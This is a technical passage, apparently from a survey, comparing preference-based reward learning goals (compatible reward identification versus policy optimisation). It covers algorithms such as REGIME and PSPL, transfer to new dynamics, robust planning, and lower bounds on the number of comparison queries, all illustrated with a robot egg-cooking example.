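A learner can need much more data if the value isn't a sum. Suppose a task is worth 1 if every stage succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie construct cases where C_sa is at most 2 and the outcome of every trajectory is known, but a learner still needs at least 2^(H−2) trajectories to get its expected regret below 1/8. For 20 stages, that is about 260,000 trajectories. Almost all the data are useless because a trajectory with one failed stage has the same outcome as one in which every stage failed.

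### Choosing the queries before anyone answers

FREEHAND is limited to the coverage its data already have. REGIME, the algorithm in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024), creates its own coverage by first exploring the environment. It collects human answers only after choosing all its queries, so many people can answer at the same time and nobody has to wait for the robot between questions.

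REGIME assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features at each stage. In a small problem such as the egg problem, the features can simply record which state-action pair occurs, so d is SA, or 6. The average features of a policy are then the probabilities with which it visits each pair. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The robot acts in the environment without any reward and learns a model of the dynamics.
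2. The learner looks for the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that the earlier choices haven't covered. It records this difference as covered and repeats the search until it has N pairs of policies.
3. The robot runs both policies of each pair once, which gives N queries.
4. People answer all the queries.
5. The learner fits the weights of the features to the answers by maximum likelihood.
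6. It outputs the policy with the highest expected return under the fitted reward and the learned dynamics.

In the egg problem, the first pair could be a policy that takes care in both cooking and serving and one that rushes both. Answers to this query alone would combine the value of careful cooking with the value of careful serving. The second pair would compare careful cooking and rushed serving with rushed cooking and careful serving, which helps to separate the two values.

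The robot can make all of these breakfasts, so REGIME avoids the assumption of Drago and colleagues that the learner can show people any sequence. But it learns about burnt eggs only to the extent that some policy produces them. Since it chooses its queries before it has any information about what people want, it has to prepare for every policy that could turn out to be best. It can therefore reuse the same trajectories for a different person or task, as long as the reward depends on the same features.

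Ignoring logarithms, the horizon and the bounds on the sizes of the features and weights, REGIME needs human labels on the order of

κ²d²/ε².

The numbers of states and actions affect this label bound only through d. An earlier online algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, which collects labels while still learning the dynamics, needs on the order of (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² labels. REGIME needs about that many trajectories too, but it uses most of them only to learn the dynamics, which requires no human labels. With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 features and a κ of 5, the numerator of the label bound falls from about 502,500 to 2,500.

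### What κ measures

Both of these guarantees contain κ, which describes how little the answers can reveal in the worst case. When the gap in return changes slightly, the preference probability p changes at a rate equal to the slope of the sigmoid, which is p(1 − p). The slope is 1/4 when the returns are equal and gets close to zero when one trajectory is much better. κ is the inverse of the smallest slope that can occur. If returns lie between 0 and r_max, no gap is larger than r_max, and

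κ = 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max).

(The formula printed in the REGIME paper has 2r_max in the exponents, but this doesn't follow from the definition, and a later section of the same paper gives the right order, e^(r_max).)

| Largest return, r_max | Chance of choosing the better trajectory at that gap | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 22 | 490 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 22,600 |
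| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 485 million |

The highest return in the egg problem is 5, so κ is about 150. At a gap of 5, people choose the better breakfast 99.3% of the time, and at a gap of 6 they choose it 99.8% of the time. Telling these two gaps apart takes many answers. The label counts are upper bounds that assume the hardest gaps matter, so a learner may need fewer labels. But κ grows exponentially with r_max, and in a task that gives rewards at every stage, r_max grows with the horizon.

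Zhan and colleagues suggest avoiding this by asking people to compare two actions in a given state instead of two whole trajectories. In their model, a person judges each action by the expected return if the robot acts optimally afterwards. The relevant gap is then how much a single mistake lowers the expected return. In the egg problem, quick cooking lowers it by 1, and so does rushing a cooked egg to the table. The largest gap is 1 instead of 5, and κ² falls from 22,600 to 26.

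This only works if people judge actions that way, which is a lot to ask. To compare quick and careful cooking, they would have to know how often quick cooking burns the egg and what a perfect robot would do next. Knox and colleagues had some success with a similar model in their grid world, but a grid world is much easier to think through than most tasks.

### Asking only what changes the behaviour

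The main argument for stopping at the weaker goal is that much of the information in a reward doesn't affect what the robot does. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) use this argument to criticize the standard way of choosing queries online. That method keeps a probability distribution over the reward's parameters and chooses the query whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about them the most. It treats all parameters as equally important, including those that affect only a few trajectories.

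Suppose Y and Z are both known to be better than W and X, but the order within each pair is unknown. That leaves four possible rankings, all equally likely. If people answer without noise, comparing W with X rules out two of the four, and so does comparing Y with Z, so the standard method rates the two queries equally. But only comparing Y with Z helps to pick the best option.

Ellis and colleagues let the designer specify what matters through a function f that scores how well two rewards agree. For each query, the learner computes the probabilities it would hold after each possible answer, and how well two rewards drawn from those probabilities would agree on average. It asks the query with the highest expected agreement. In the example, let f be 1 if two rewards have the same best option and 0 otherwise. Expected agreement is 1/2 before any query. Comparing W with X leaves it at 1/2, while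 comparing Y with Z instead raises it to 1.

They compared their method with the standard one in three experiments, each of which collected answers in one domain and tested the learned reward in another:

- In an artificial task, the reward was a weighted sum of 15 features, and 10 of the features had a different distribution in the test domain.
- In a simulation of a robot arm feeding a patient, the learner had to find out where to hold the spoon. It asked about one model of arm and then used the reward for another.
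- In a language task, it learned a reward for the quality of writing from comments on a Reddit forum about veterinary questions, then applied it to a forum about philosophy.

Their method did better in all three, by up to 85% according to Ellis and colleagues. The scores measured how well the learned reward predicted answers in the new domain, how similarly it ranked trajectories there and, for the robot arm, how far it was from the true reward on a standard measure. However, a computer program gave all the answers, choosing the option with the higher reward about 95% of the time. Even in the Reddit experiment, the "true" preferences were random combinations of features such as sentiment and readability. The experiments show that aiming queries at what matters helps when the learner knows what matters and has the right model of how people answer.

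They also don't make a case for policy optimisation alone. All the measures of agreement in the experiments compare rewards across many trajectories, rather than testing only whether two rewards lead to the same best policy. If f covered every possible trajectory, the method's goal would be something close to a compatible reward. But the objection about wasted queries does apply to compatible reward identification, because it also has to determine preferences between trajectories that the robot will never produce.

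A 2020 method by Wilde, Kulić and Smith is closer to the weaker goal. It looks for the two plausible rewards where mistaking one for the other would do the most harm, and shows people the best trajectory under each. Ellis and colleagues report that it finds the best trajectory faster than the standard method. Its drawback is that the learner must be able to compute the best trajectory for any reward it considers.

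### Identifying the best policy

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) aim directly at the best policy in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*. They count only simple regret, which is the regret of the policy the learner outputs at the end, so any bad breakfasts the robot makes while learning don't count. They argue that this suits the training of chatbots and image generators, where developers have many old comparisons but few opportunities to ask new questions, and where the quality of the finished model is what matters.

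Their algorithm, PSPL, starts from a set of old comparisons and uses them to assign probabilities to the possible rewards and dynamics. It then repeats the following steps for K episodes:

1. Draw two combinations of a reward and dynamics at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. Compute the best policy for each combination.
3. Run each policy once, and ask a person which trajectory is better.
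4. Update the probabilities.

At the end, it outputs the best policy for the most probable reward and dynamics.

Each query therefore compares two policies that might be the best, given what the learner knows so far. In the egg problem, one of the first draws might favour hurrying and the other care, and the person would compare the resulting breakfasts. Once the answers show that careful cooking is better, both draws nearly always lead to the careful policy. The learner then rarely asks about burnt eggs, so its estimate of their reward stays poor.

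The algorithm also accounts for how good the rater is, using two parameters. One describes how consistently the rater chooses the trajectory they believe is better, and the other describes how close their beliefs are to the true reward. For a fixed set of old comparisons, the simple regret after K episodes is at most of order √(S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithms, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound.

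Agnihotri and colleagues tested an approximate version, because the exact probabilities are hard to compute. It had lower regret than two earlier algorithms on two standard test problems, swimming against a current and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Having more old comparisons or better raters reduced the regret further. They also applied it to image generation, using a dataset of more than 500,000 human preferences between pairs of images, and the resulting images scored higher than those from one earlier method. The scores came from a reward function and were averaged over only five runs, so they are limited evidence that people would prefer these images.

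The theoretical bound also shrinks exponentially as the number of old comparisons grows, if the rater is competent. This is hard to accept as stated, because the bound depends on the size of the old dataset and the rater's competence but not on coverage. If all the old comparisons are between W and X, even a perfect rater's answers provide no information about Z. Agnihotri and colleagues say that their method accounts for coverage by counting how often each state-action pair appears in the old data, but those counts don't appear in the final bound. The bound can only hold if the old trajectories already include what the best policy does.

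## Why does the weaker goal guarantee less?

Policy optimisation guarantees a good policy in only one environment. This is Drago and colleagues' main reason for pursuing the stronger goal. They argue that a learned reward should still work for a new robot or in a slightly different environment, and they cite Stuart Russell's view that rewards transfer better than policies. They take this argument from work on inverse reinforcement learning and don't prove it for their own setting, though the proof is short when people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model.

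### One reward for every kitchen

As the egg problem showed, a compatible reward under the Bradley-Terry model differs from the true one only by a constant for each stage, and these constants shift every return by the same total, C. So for every policy π,

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + C.

Any two policies therefore differ in value by the same amount under both rewards, so both rewards have the same best policy, whatever the dynamics and the starting state.

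Suppose the robot gets a better stove, on which quick cooking burns the egg only 10% of the time instead of half the time. Cooking quickly and serving carefully now has an expected return of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, while doing both carefully still has 4. Once the robot learns how often the new stove burns eggs, it can use a compatible reward to work out that it should now cook quickly, without anyone answering more questions.

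The learned reward that scores a burnt egg at −50 instead of 0 did no harm on the old stove. On the new one, it gives the hurried policy an expected return of 1 + 3.6 − 5 = −0.4, so the robot keeps cooking carefully and has a regret of 0.6.

With a finite number of answers, no learner finds a compatible reward exactly. Drago and colleagues measure the error by the Hausdorff distance between the set of rewards that the learner is left with and the compatible set. If this distance is at most ε, then every reward in the learner's set is within ε of some compatible reward in every entry. Over H stages, these errors add up to at most Hε, so Ĵ(π) lies within Hε of J(π) + C for every policy. The inequality from the previous section then gives

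J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)] ≤ (Hε − C) + (Hε + C) = 2Hε.

For breakfast, with two stages and an ε of 0.1, the regret is at most 0.4. On the original stove, the second-best way of making breakfast is worse than the best by 1, so the robot still finds the best one. The error can change the robot's choice when two policies are close in value. On a stove that burns 22% of quickly cooked eggs, hurrying is worth 4.12 and taking care is worth 4. If the learned reward is 0.1 too low for quick cooking and 0.1 too high for careful cooking, the robot takes care and loses 0.12.

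The bound grows with the horizon. To keep the regret below 1 in a task with 100 stages, every entry has to be accurate to within 0.005.

### What has to stay the same

The derivation works only if the states, actions and horizon stay the same. For example, a reward learned for boiled eggs assigns no value to a poached one. Rewards in this setting can also differ from stage to stage, so if the robot has to wash up after serving, there is no learned reward for that third stage.

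Tasks that can end early cause a less obvious problem, which Knox and colleagues ran into in their experiments. Suppose a robot gets a reward of -1 for every step it takes to reach a goal, which ends the episode. If we add 2 to the reward of every step, the difference in return between any two clips of equal length stays the same, so people's answers don't change. But the robot now gets a reward of 1 for every step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length.

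A fixed horizon solves the problem if "finished" is treated as a state in which the robot waits for the remaining stages. The constant for a stage then applies to both waiting and walking. A compatible reward must have the correct difference between the rewards for waiting and walking, so the robot still goes to the goal.

The guarantee also depends on showing people sequences that can't happen. In the earlier kitchen, where quick cooking always burnt the egg, a reward of −4 for quick cooking and 5 for serving a burnt egg fitted every comparison of possible breakfasts. On the new stove, that reward gives the hurried policy a value of −4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.1, so the robot cooks carefully and again has a regret of 0.6. If the learner can only show people what the old kitchen could produce, even unlimited answers don't guarantee a good policy in the new one.

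### When the best option disappears

The weaker goal can fail even without uncertainty about the dynamics. In the earlier example, the four options W, X, Y and Z have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Only Y and Z are available at first, so the learner asks only about those two, often enough to learn that Z is better by exactly 1.

| Option | True reward | A reward that fits the answers | A compatible reward |
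|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Choice between Y and Z | Z | Z | Z |
| Choice among W, X and Y | Y | W | Y |

Both learned rewards lead the learner to pick Z, so both give a regret of 0 and meet the weaker goal. Then Z becomes unavailable, and W and X become available. With the reward that merely fits the answers, the learner picks W, whose true reward is 0, and has a regret of 2, the highest possible among W, X and Y. With the compatible reward, it picks Y and has no regret.

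The learner didn't make a mistake in the first situation. The answers to its queries contained no information about W and X, and it didn't need any. Keeping the policy instead of the reward wouldn't help, because the policy is to choose Z.

Options do change in practice, for example in the allocation of donor hearts. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the results of a whole allocation system, including deaths on the waiting list, outcomes after transplants and equity. Earlier studies had often asked which of two patients should come first, and Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking this confuses the means with the ends.

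The researchers deliberately used hypothetical results, whether or not a current policy could produce them, because the achievable results change with the supply of donors, the patients and medical practice. Their method uses about 40 queries per participant to learn how much weight that person gives to each objective. This approximates the person's utility for every combination of results, so the hospitals could reuse the approximation when the options change.

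An allocation policy optimised for the participants' combined weights achieved 95% of the best utility possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Both scores are measured using the learned utility, so they show how much a policy can gain if the weights are right, but they don't test the weights on a later set of options.

### When the order is not enough

With noise-free answers, the "stronger" goal isn't always stronger, because the order of the outcomes may not settle which of two policies is better when chance is involved. For example, rewards of (1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) for three outcomes give the same order, so both are compatible. Suppose the robot can choose either the middle outcome for certain or an even gamble between the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average under both rewards, which is less than the middle outcome's 0.6 under the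 first but more than its 0.1 under the second.

If the second reward is the true one and the learner finds the first, its regret is 0.4. The regret can be much larger. Suppose the gamble gives the best outcome 99% of the time, and the middle outcome is really worth 0.01. A reward of 0.995 for the middle outcome is still compatible, but a robot that follows it takes the middle outcome instead of the gamble and has a regret of 0.98 out of a possible 1. The learner has then achieved compatible reward identification but failed at policy optimisation, even though the environment never changed.

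This is why Skalse and colleagues treat noise-free comparisons as an exception. Knox and colleagues prove the same point with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9, but noise-free answers are the same in both cases.

Drago and colleagues' second example involves no chance and uses clips that are shorter than the task. A robot can finish directly with a penalty of 10, or take a detour of two steps with a penalty of 4 each. The detour is better because its total penalty is 8. If the penalty for each step were 6, the detour would total 12 and the direct route would be better. But people who compare single steps without noise give the same answers in both cases, since one step of the detour has a smaller penalty than finishing directly. They avoid this problem by using whole trajectories.

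The compatible reward learned from noise-free answers about whole trajectories also transfers to other environments with deterministic dynamics. It ranks every sequence of H state-action pairs correctly, including those that the current environment can't produce. The robot can therefore use it to find the best available sequence from any starting state in any such environment.

Noise-free answers can also reveal the size of the gaps if the learner can adjust what it shows. Zilberstein and colleagues can vary each objective continuously, and so look for the point where a person is indifferent between fewer deaths on the waiting list and better results after transplants. That point gives the ratio between the two weights. With a fixed list of three outcomes, the learner has nothing to adjust unless it can ask about gambles.

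### Rewards that depend on what happens next

Skalse and colleagues also proved a result about transfer that seems to contradict the guarantee for compatible rewards. In their setting, a reward can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. For example, quick cooking could earn a reward of x if the egg comes out cooked and y if it burns.

Suppose that the true values of x and y are both 1. On the old stove each result is equally likely, so x = −9 and y = 11 also give an average of 1. A learner that learns only the average can't tell these rewards from the true ones. On the new stove, the incorrect rewards average 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 11 = −7. The hurried policy then appears to be worth −3.4 instead of 4.6, so the robot cooks carefully.

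There is nothing special about −7. For any number L, we can find an x and y that satisfy both

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.9x + 0.1y = L.

The first equation keeps the reward consistent with what the learner saw on the old stove, and the second sets its average on the new one. The theorem extends this to all state-action pairs at once. Suppose the data determine only the average reward of each pair under the old dynamics. Then for any averages we choose under the new dynamics for the pairs whose dynamics have changed, some reward has those averages and fits the data perfectly. The proof solves two equations like these for each changed pair, which is always possible because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that such data can't guarantee an optimal policy if the dynamics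 differ at all.

The theorem relies on x and y being separate numbers. As Skalse and colleagues point out in an appendix, x and y are the same number if the reward depends only on the state and action, and the first equation then fixes that number at 1. Drago and colleagues use such rewards, so the two results don't conflict.

The simpler form is still an assumption about what people care about. In the egg problem, a person who dislikes burning can express this in the reward for the next stage, when the robot serves the burnt egg. Serving has no next stage, so if the person minds whether the robot drops the plate, the reward for serving has to be an average over whether the plate falls. This average would be wrong for a robot with a better grip. The designer can fix this by adding a final stage that records whether the plate fell.

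#### Which kinds of feedback transfer

The theorem covers any data that can be derived from the Q-function, which gives the expected return of taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. Demonstrations are the main example, because an expert chooses actions before knowing their outcomes.

Comparisons of trajectories contain more information, because people see what happened. If the robot cooks two breakfasts quickly, burns one and serves both carefully, the unburnt breakfast is better by 4 under the true rewards. With x = −9 and y = 11, it would be worse by 16, so people's answers would quickly rule those rewards out. Bradley-Terry comparisons of fragments leave undetermined only the rewards of transitions that the old environment couldn't produce. Transfer fails only if the new environment makes some of those transitions possible.

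This is a problem for the alternative model of Knox and colleagues, in which people judge trajectories by how much expected return each choice loses. They prove that such answers identify the best policies even without noise, an advantage over comparisons of returns. But the Q-function determines these losses, so the transfer theorem applies.

The problem exists even when rewards depend only on states and actions. For example, a false reward might give −1 for quick cooking, 0 for careful cooking and 4 for serving a burnt egg in either way, and match the true reward for serving a cooked egg. On the old stove, quick cooking lowers the expected return by 1 under both the true and the false reward. Rushing a cooked egg to the table also loses 1 under both, and how the robot serves a burnt egg makes no difference, so the two rewards lead to identical answers. On the new stove, quick cooking is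 worth 3 under the false reward and careful cooking is worth 4, so the robot cooks carefully and misses the better policy. This can happen because people who judge decisions tell the learner what is best in the kitchen they have in mind.

One remedy is to collect feedback in several environments. If the learner knows the average reward for quick cooking on both stoves, it has two equations and can solve for x and y. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops this idea for demonstrations. The expert first demonstrates under each available set of dynamics, and the method then chooses the dynamics expected to be most informative. The resulting reward transfers to all the dynamics used for learning. For new dynamics, an error remains that depends on which aspects of the reward the demonstrations never revealed.

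### When the weaker goal loses nothing

All the failures of the weaker goal in this section come from a change in the environment or the options. If both stay the same, the user needs only a policy with low regret. To find one, the learner needs answers that cover what the target policy does, as in the guarantee for FREEHAND, and it must not overrate the alternatives.

If no prompt becomes more than k times as common, a policy's average regret grows at most k-fold, because the regret on a single prompt is never negative. For example, a chatbot's policy might have a regret of 5 on 1% of prompts and none on the rest, for an average of 0.05. If those prompts become 20 times as common, the average rises to 1. A reward within ε of a compatible one keeps the regret at or below 2ε on every prompt, so the average stays within that bound however common each prompt becomes. Neither guarantee covers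 prompts that were absent from the original problem.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Between the two goals lies the option of accepting that several rewards fit the answers and choosing a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop this approach for any kind of feedback and any use of the reward. The feedback leaves a feasible set of rewards. The intended use comes with a loss, which says how bad a choice would be if a given reward were the true one. For planning in a new environment, the loss is the regret there. The learner then chooses the policy π that minimises

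the largest value of loss(r, π) over all feasible rewards r.

This smallest worst-case loss is called the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. If it is too high, the learner needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee.

The table shows their rule applied to the choice among W, X and Y when Z is no longer available. The learner knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 3, and each query reveals the exact difference in reward between two options.

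| Queries answered | Robust choice | Worst-case regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y and Z | W 43%, X 43%, Y 14% | 1.71 | 1.29 |
| Also Y and W | X 33%, Y 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Also Y and X | Y | 0 | 0 |

After the first query, any single option could have a regret of 3, so the learner does better by choosing at random. It gives Y a low probability because Y can't be worth more than 2, while W and X could each be worth 3. The choice is poor, but the learner can detect that the answers so far aren't enough to make a good one. The second query shows that Y is better than W by 2. Since Z is better than Y by 1 and rewards range from 0 to 3, W must be worth 0, Y 2 and Z 3, and only the reward of X is still unknown. A user who can tolerate a regret of 0.7 could stop there, before the learner has found a compatible reward.

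FREEHAND also plans for the worst case, but it maximises the advantage over a reference. With Y as the reference, it would choose Y. Lazzati and Metelli minimise regret, so they also count what is lost by missing a better option. Their main concern also differs, because their feasible set can remain large even with unlimited data.

They contrast their approach with that of Skalse and colleagues, who call feedback sufficient only if all the rewards that fit it lead to the same result. In their example, one reward gives three actions the values 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The best action is different, so the feedback fails the strict test. But if Δ is 0.1, always taking the first action costs at most 0.1. (The paper recommends an equal mixture of the first two actions as even better, but this would cost 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action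 about 91% of the time and costs at most 0.091.)

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, addresses only one of these problems, estimating how much better one given policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences that any feasible reward allows and returns the midpoint. In a small simulated driving task with six pieces of feedback, Rob-ReL found that the difference could be anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02, so the feedback didn't even determine which policy was better. It returned 0.20, with a maximum error of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. A learner that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

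Caution is a drawback if the worst case is unlikely. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) notes that worst-case methods often lead to rather conservative decisions in practice, and looks for a single representative utility function instead. The learner could also minimise the average loss, but it would then need to know how probable each feasible reward is.

The robust approach also requires knowing what the reward will be used for. If the future environment is unknown, Lazzati and Metelli suggest using the distance between rewards as the loss. The learner then has to narrow down the whole reward, which is close to the stronger goal.

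### Are compatible rewards safer and easier to interpret?

Drago and colleagues (2026) say in their abstract that compatible reward identification ensures "higher transferability, safety, and interpretability". The derivation above supports the claim about transferability, within its limits. The paper doesn't define safety or interpretability, prove anything about them or measure them in its simulations.

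There is a reasonable argument that identifying a compatible reward is safer, because a robot that maximises a learned reward tends to find whatever that reward overrates, such as a burnt egg scored at 10. If every entry of the learned reward is within ε of a compatible reward, it can overstate one policy's advantage over another by at most 2Hε. This bound holds even for unusual policies that nobody thought to ask about.

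But the argument only covers errors in learning what people prefer. If people like a breakfast because it looks good on video, a compatible reward reproduces that mistake everywhere. The guarantee also covers only expected return, so it allows a policy that occasionally causes a disaster, unless the person's rewards make the disaster bad enough to outweigh the benefits. When answers are noise-free and actions have uncertain results, even that guarantee no longer holds.

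Learning the reward could be dangerous. To find out how bad a kitchen fire is, the learner has to show someone a fire, which is harmless in a simulation or a written description. But if future methods have to produce their trajectories by acting in the real environment, as Drago and colleagues propose, a robot pursuing the stronger goal would have a reason to start fires that a policy learner could avoid.

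The case for interpretability is weaker. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gaps within a stage have a clear meaning, such as that the person values quick cooking 1 more than careful cooking, but the individual numbers don't, because each stage has an arbitrary constant. A compatible reward could give every action at the cooking stage at least 10, which might look like strong approval of everything the robot does there. With noise-free answers, the only reliable information is the order of the entries within a stage and whatever the ranking of whole trajectories adds.

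A compatible reward is at least less misleading to someone who reads it correctly. The reward that gave W and Z a value of 3 each suggests that the person likes them equally, although nobody had asked about W. However, a reward table for a realistic task could have millions of entries, and a neural network that computes the right rewards is no easier to read than one that computes the wrong ones.

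## How many queries are needed when answers are noise-free?

A person who answers without noise always gives the same answer to a given query, so the learner never has to repeat one. Real people are rarely this consistent, but Knox and colleagues still think the case is worth studying, partly because it helps explain how much data a learner needs when there is little noise.

To identify a compatible reward, the learner needs a sufficient query set. A compatible reward must rank the state-action pairs correctly within each stage, because two trajectories can differ in a single pair. Drago and colleagues prove two lower bounds on the number of queries, and both count only the queries needed for this ranking.

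The counts assume that no two returns are equal. In the model, an indifferent person picks at random, so even a long run of identical answers could be luck, and the learner could never completely rule out a tie.

### When all queries are fixed in advance

An offline learner chooses every query before anyone answers. Theorem 4.1 of Drago and colleagues states that in the worst case it needs at least

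H × SA(SA − 1)/2

queries, which is one for every two state-action pairs at every stage. We can prove this for the four options W, X, Y and Z in four steps:

1. Suppose the learner leaves out the query between X and Y.
2. Suppose also that the true order, from worst to best, is W, X, Y, Z, so that X and Y are neighbours.
3. Now swap X and Y. W is still worse than both and Z is still better than both, so the answers to the other five queries stay the same.
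4. Both orders fit all the answers, so the learner can't tell which is right.

The learner knows nothing about the order when it chooses its queries, and any two options may turn out to be neighbours. It must therefore compare every pair, which takes 4 × 3/2 = 6 queries for four options. *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using t-Comparators* (2024) calls this result folklore and proves it in almost the same way, by placing two uncompared options at the bottom of the order.

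In the worst case, the learner can't save queries by showing trajectories that differ at more than one stage. Suppose the rewards of X and Y at the first stage differ by only 0.001, while all other differences are much larger and never cancel out. If a query compares X with Y but also includes a difference at another stage, the larger difference decides the answer, and swapping X and Y doesn't change it. So the learner can find the order of X and Y only from a query that isolates them.

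With 25 state-action pairs, each stage needs 25 × 24/2 = 300 queries, and five stages need 1,500.

A learner can ask fewer questions if people rank more than two options at a time. With the method in *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using t-Comparators*, the learner could divide 25 options into five groups of five and ask people to rank the ten options in each pair of groups. Any two options then appear together in at least one ranking, so ten rankings replace the 300 pairwise queries, although each ranking takes a person much longer than a comparison.

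### When each query can depend on earlier answers

An online learner can skip queries whose answers it can work out. If Y is better than X and X is better than W, it doesn't need to compare Y with W. For four options, it can proceed as follows:

1. Compare X with W, and Z with Y. Here X and Z win.
2. Compare the two winners. Z beats X, so Z is the best of all four.
3. Compare the two losers. Y beats W, so W is the worst.
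4. Compare the remaining two, X and Y. Y wins, which completes the order.

Five queries are always enough to rank four options, and no method can guarantee to finish with four. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. Each query has two possible answers, so four queries can produce at most 2⁴ = 16 different sequences of answers. At least two of the 24 orders would share a sequence, and the learner couldn't tell them apart. A learner can finish with three queries if it happens to compare each option with its neighbour in the order.

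The same counting works for any number of options. A stage with SA state-action pairs has (SA)! possible orders, and each answer at best halves the number that remain. The learner therefore needs at least log₂((SA)!) queries for one stage and H times as many for H stages. This number grows in proportion to H × SA × log(SA), which is Theorem 4.2. Drago and colleagues prove it by noting that the learner has to sort the pairs at every stage, and that the number of comparisons sorting takes is already known.

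For 25 state-action pairs, log₂(25!) is 83.7, so one stage needs at least 84 queries and five stages need about 420. (The expression H × SA × log₂(SA) gives 580, but the theorem only describes the rate of growth and leaves out a constant factor.)

The counting bound is close to the number of queries a learner needs, though sometimes slightly too low. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, used an exhaustive computer search to prove that sorting 16 items takes 46 comparisons, one more than the counting bound. Ford and Johnson's 1959 method sorts 25 items with at most 86 comparisons, so a learner could sort all five stages with at most 430 queries.

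An online learner saves more queries as the problem grows. For 1,000 state-action pairs, an offline learner needs 499,500 queries per stage, while the counting bound for an online learner is 8,530. However, the online learner must wait for answers before choosing its next query. It can sort the stages in parallel, with a different person answering for each one.

### When only the best option matters

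In a single decision, policy optimisation requires finding only the best option. An online learner can do this by keeping the best option so far, comparing it with each remaining option in turn, and replacing it whenever it loses. This takes n − 1 queries for n options.

York University's lecture slides *3101F19 lower bounds* (2019) prove that no method can guarantee finding the best of n options in fewer than n − 1 queries. Every option except the best must lose at least once, because an option that has never lost could still be the best. Each query produces only one loser, so n − 1 losers require at least n − 1 queries. Finding the best option therefore takes 3 queries for four options and 24 for twenty-five, compared with 5 and at least 84 for finding the full order.

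This advantage disappears when all queries are fixed in advance. If the learner skips a pair, those two options could be the best two, and no other answer would show which of them is better. An offline learner therefore needs all 300 queries for 25 options, even to find only the best one.

Two rounds take far fewer queries than one. In the first round, the learner could divide the 25 options into four groups of four and three groups of three, and compare every pair within each group, which takes 4 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 33 queries. In the second round, it compares every pair of the seven winners, which takes 21 more, for a total of 54. For large n, the number of queries in two rounds has to grow at least in proportion to n^(4/3), a result that *Sorted Top-k in Rounds* (2019) attributes to Alon and Azar.

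| Task | Queries for 4 options | Queries for 25 options |
|---|---|---|
| Full order, offline | 6 | 300 |
| Full order, online | 5 | 84 to 86 |
| Best option, offline | 6 | 300 |
| Best option, two rounds | 3 | 54 with the groups above |
| Best option, online | 3 | 24 |

The counts for the best option assume that no chance is involved, since the order alone may otherwise not determine the best policy.

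### Why sorting every stage is not enough

With two or more stages, a learner may sort the rewards at every stage and still lack a compatible reward. Suppose the first stage offers a reward of 1 or 0, and the second offers x or 0. We write (1, 0) for the trajectory that earns 1 at the first stage and 0 at the second.

| Query | Preferred if x = 2 | Preferred if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 at the first stage | 1 | 1 |
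| x or 0 at the second stage | x | x |
| (1, 0) or (0, x) | (0, x) | (1, 0) |

Both values of x give the same order within each stage but opposite preferences between (1, 0) and (0, x), so sorting within stages cannot determine which value is right.

Whether this matters for the policy depends on the environment. If the robot can earn both rewards, it does so whatever x is. But if it only has time to do one of the two steps properly, and the learner believes x is 0.5 when it is really 2, the robot chooses (1, 0) and gets a return of 1 instead of 2.

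The true number of queries can therefore be much higher than the lower bounds. For an offline learner, we can extend the swapping argument from neighbours within a stage to any two trajectories. Suppose the learner omits a query and all its equivalents. We can then choose rewards that make the returns of its two trajectories almost equal, while the returns in every non-equivalent query are clearly different. This is possible because equal returns in the omitted query impose one equation on the rewards, and equal returns in any non-equivalent query would impose a different one. A tiny change in the rewards then reverses the answer to the omitted query and its equivalents, but no others. So the offline learner needs at least one query from each set of equivalent queries.

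To count these, note that two trajectories can contain the same state-action pair at a given stage or two different ones, which gives SA(SA − 1) + 1 possibilities. Over H stages, we multiply these possibilities together, subtract the case where the trajectories are identical, and halve the result because it doesn't matter which trajectory comes first:

((SA(SA − 1) + 1)^H − 1)/2.

With one stage, this formula gives the same bound as Theorem 4.1. In the egg problem, which has six state-action pairs and two stages, the formula gives 480 queries, while the theorem gives 30. With 25 state-action pairs and five stages, the formula gives about 39 trillion, while the theorem gives 1,500.

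The theorem is still correct, since it is only a lower bound. But Drago and colleagues assume summed rewards because the number of queries would otherwise grow exponentially with the horizon. With summed rewards, the number still grows exponentially if answers are noise-free and all queries are fixed in advance.

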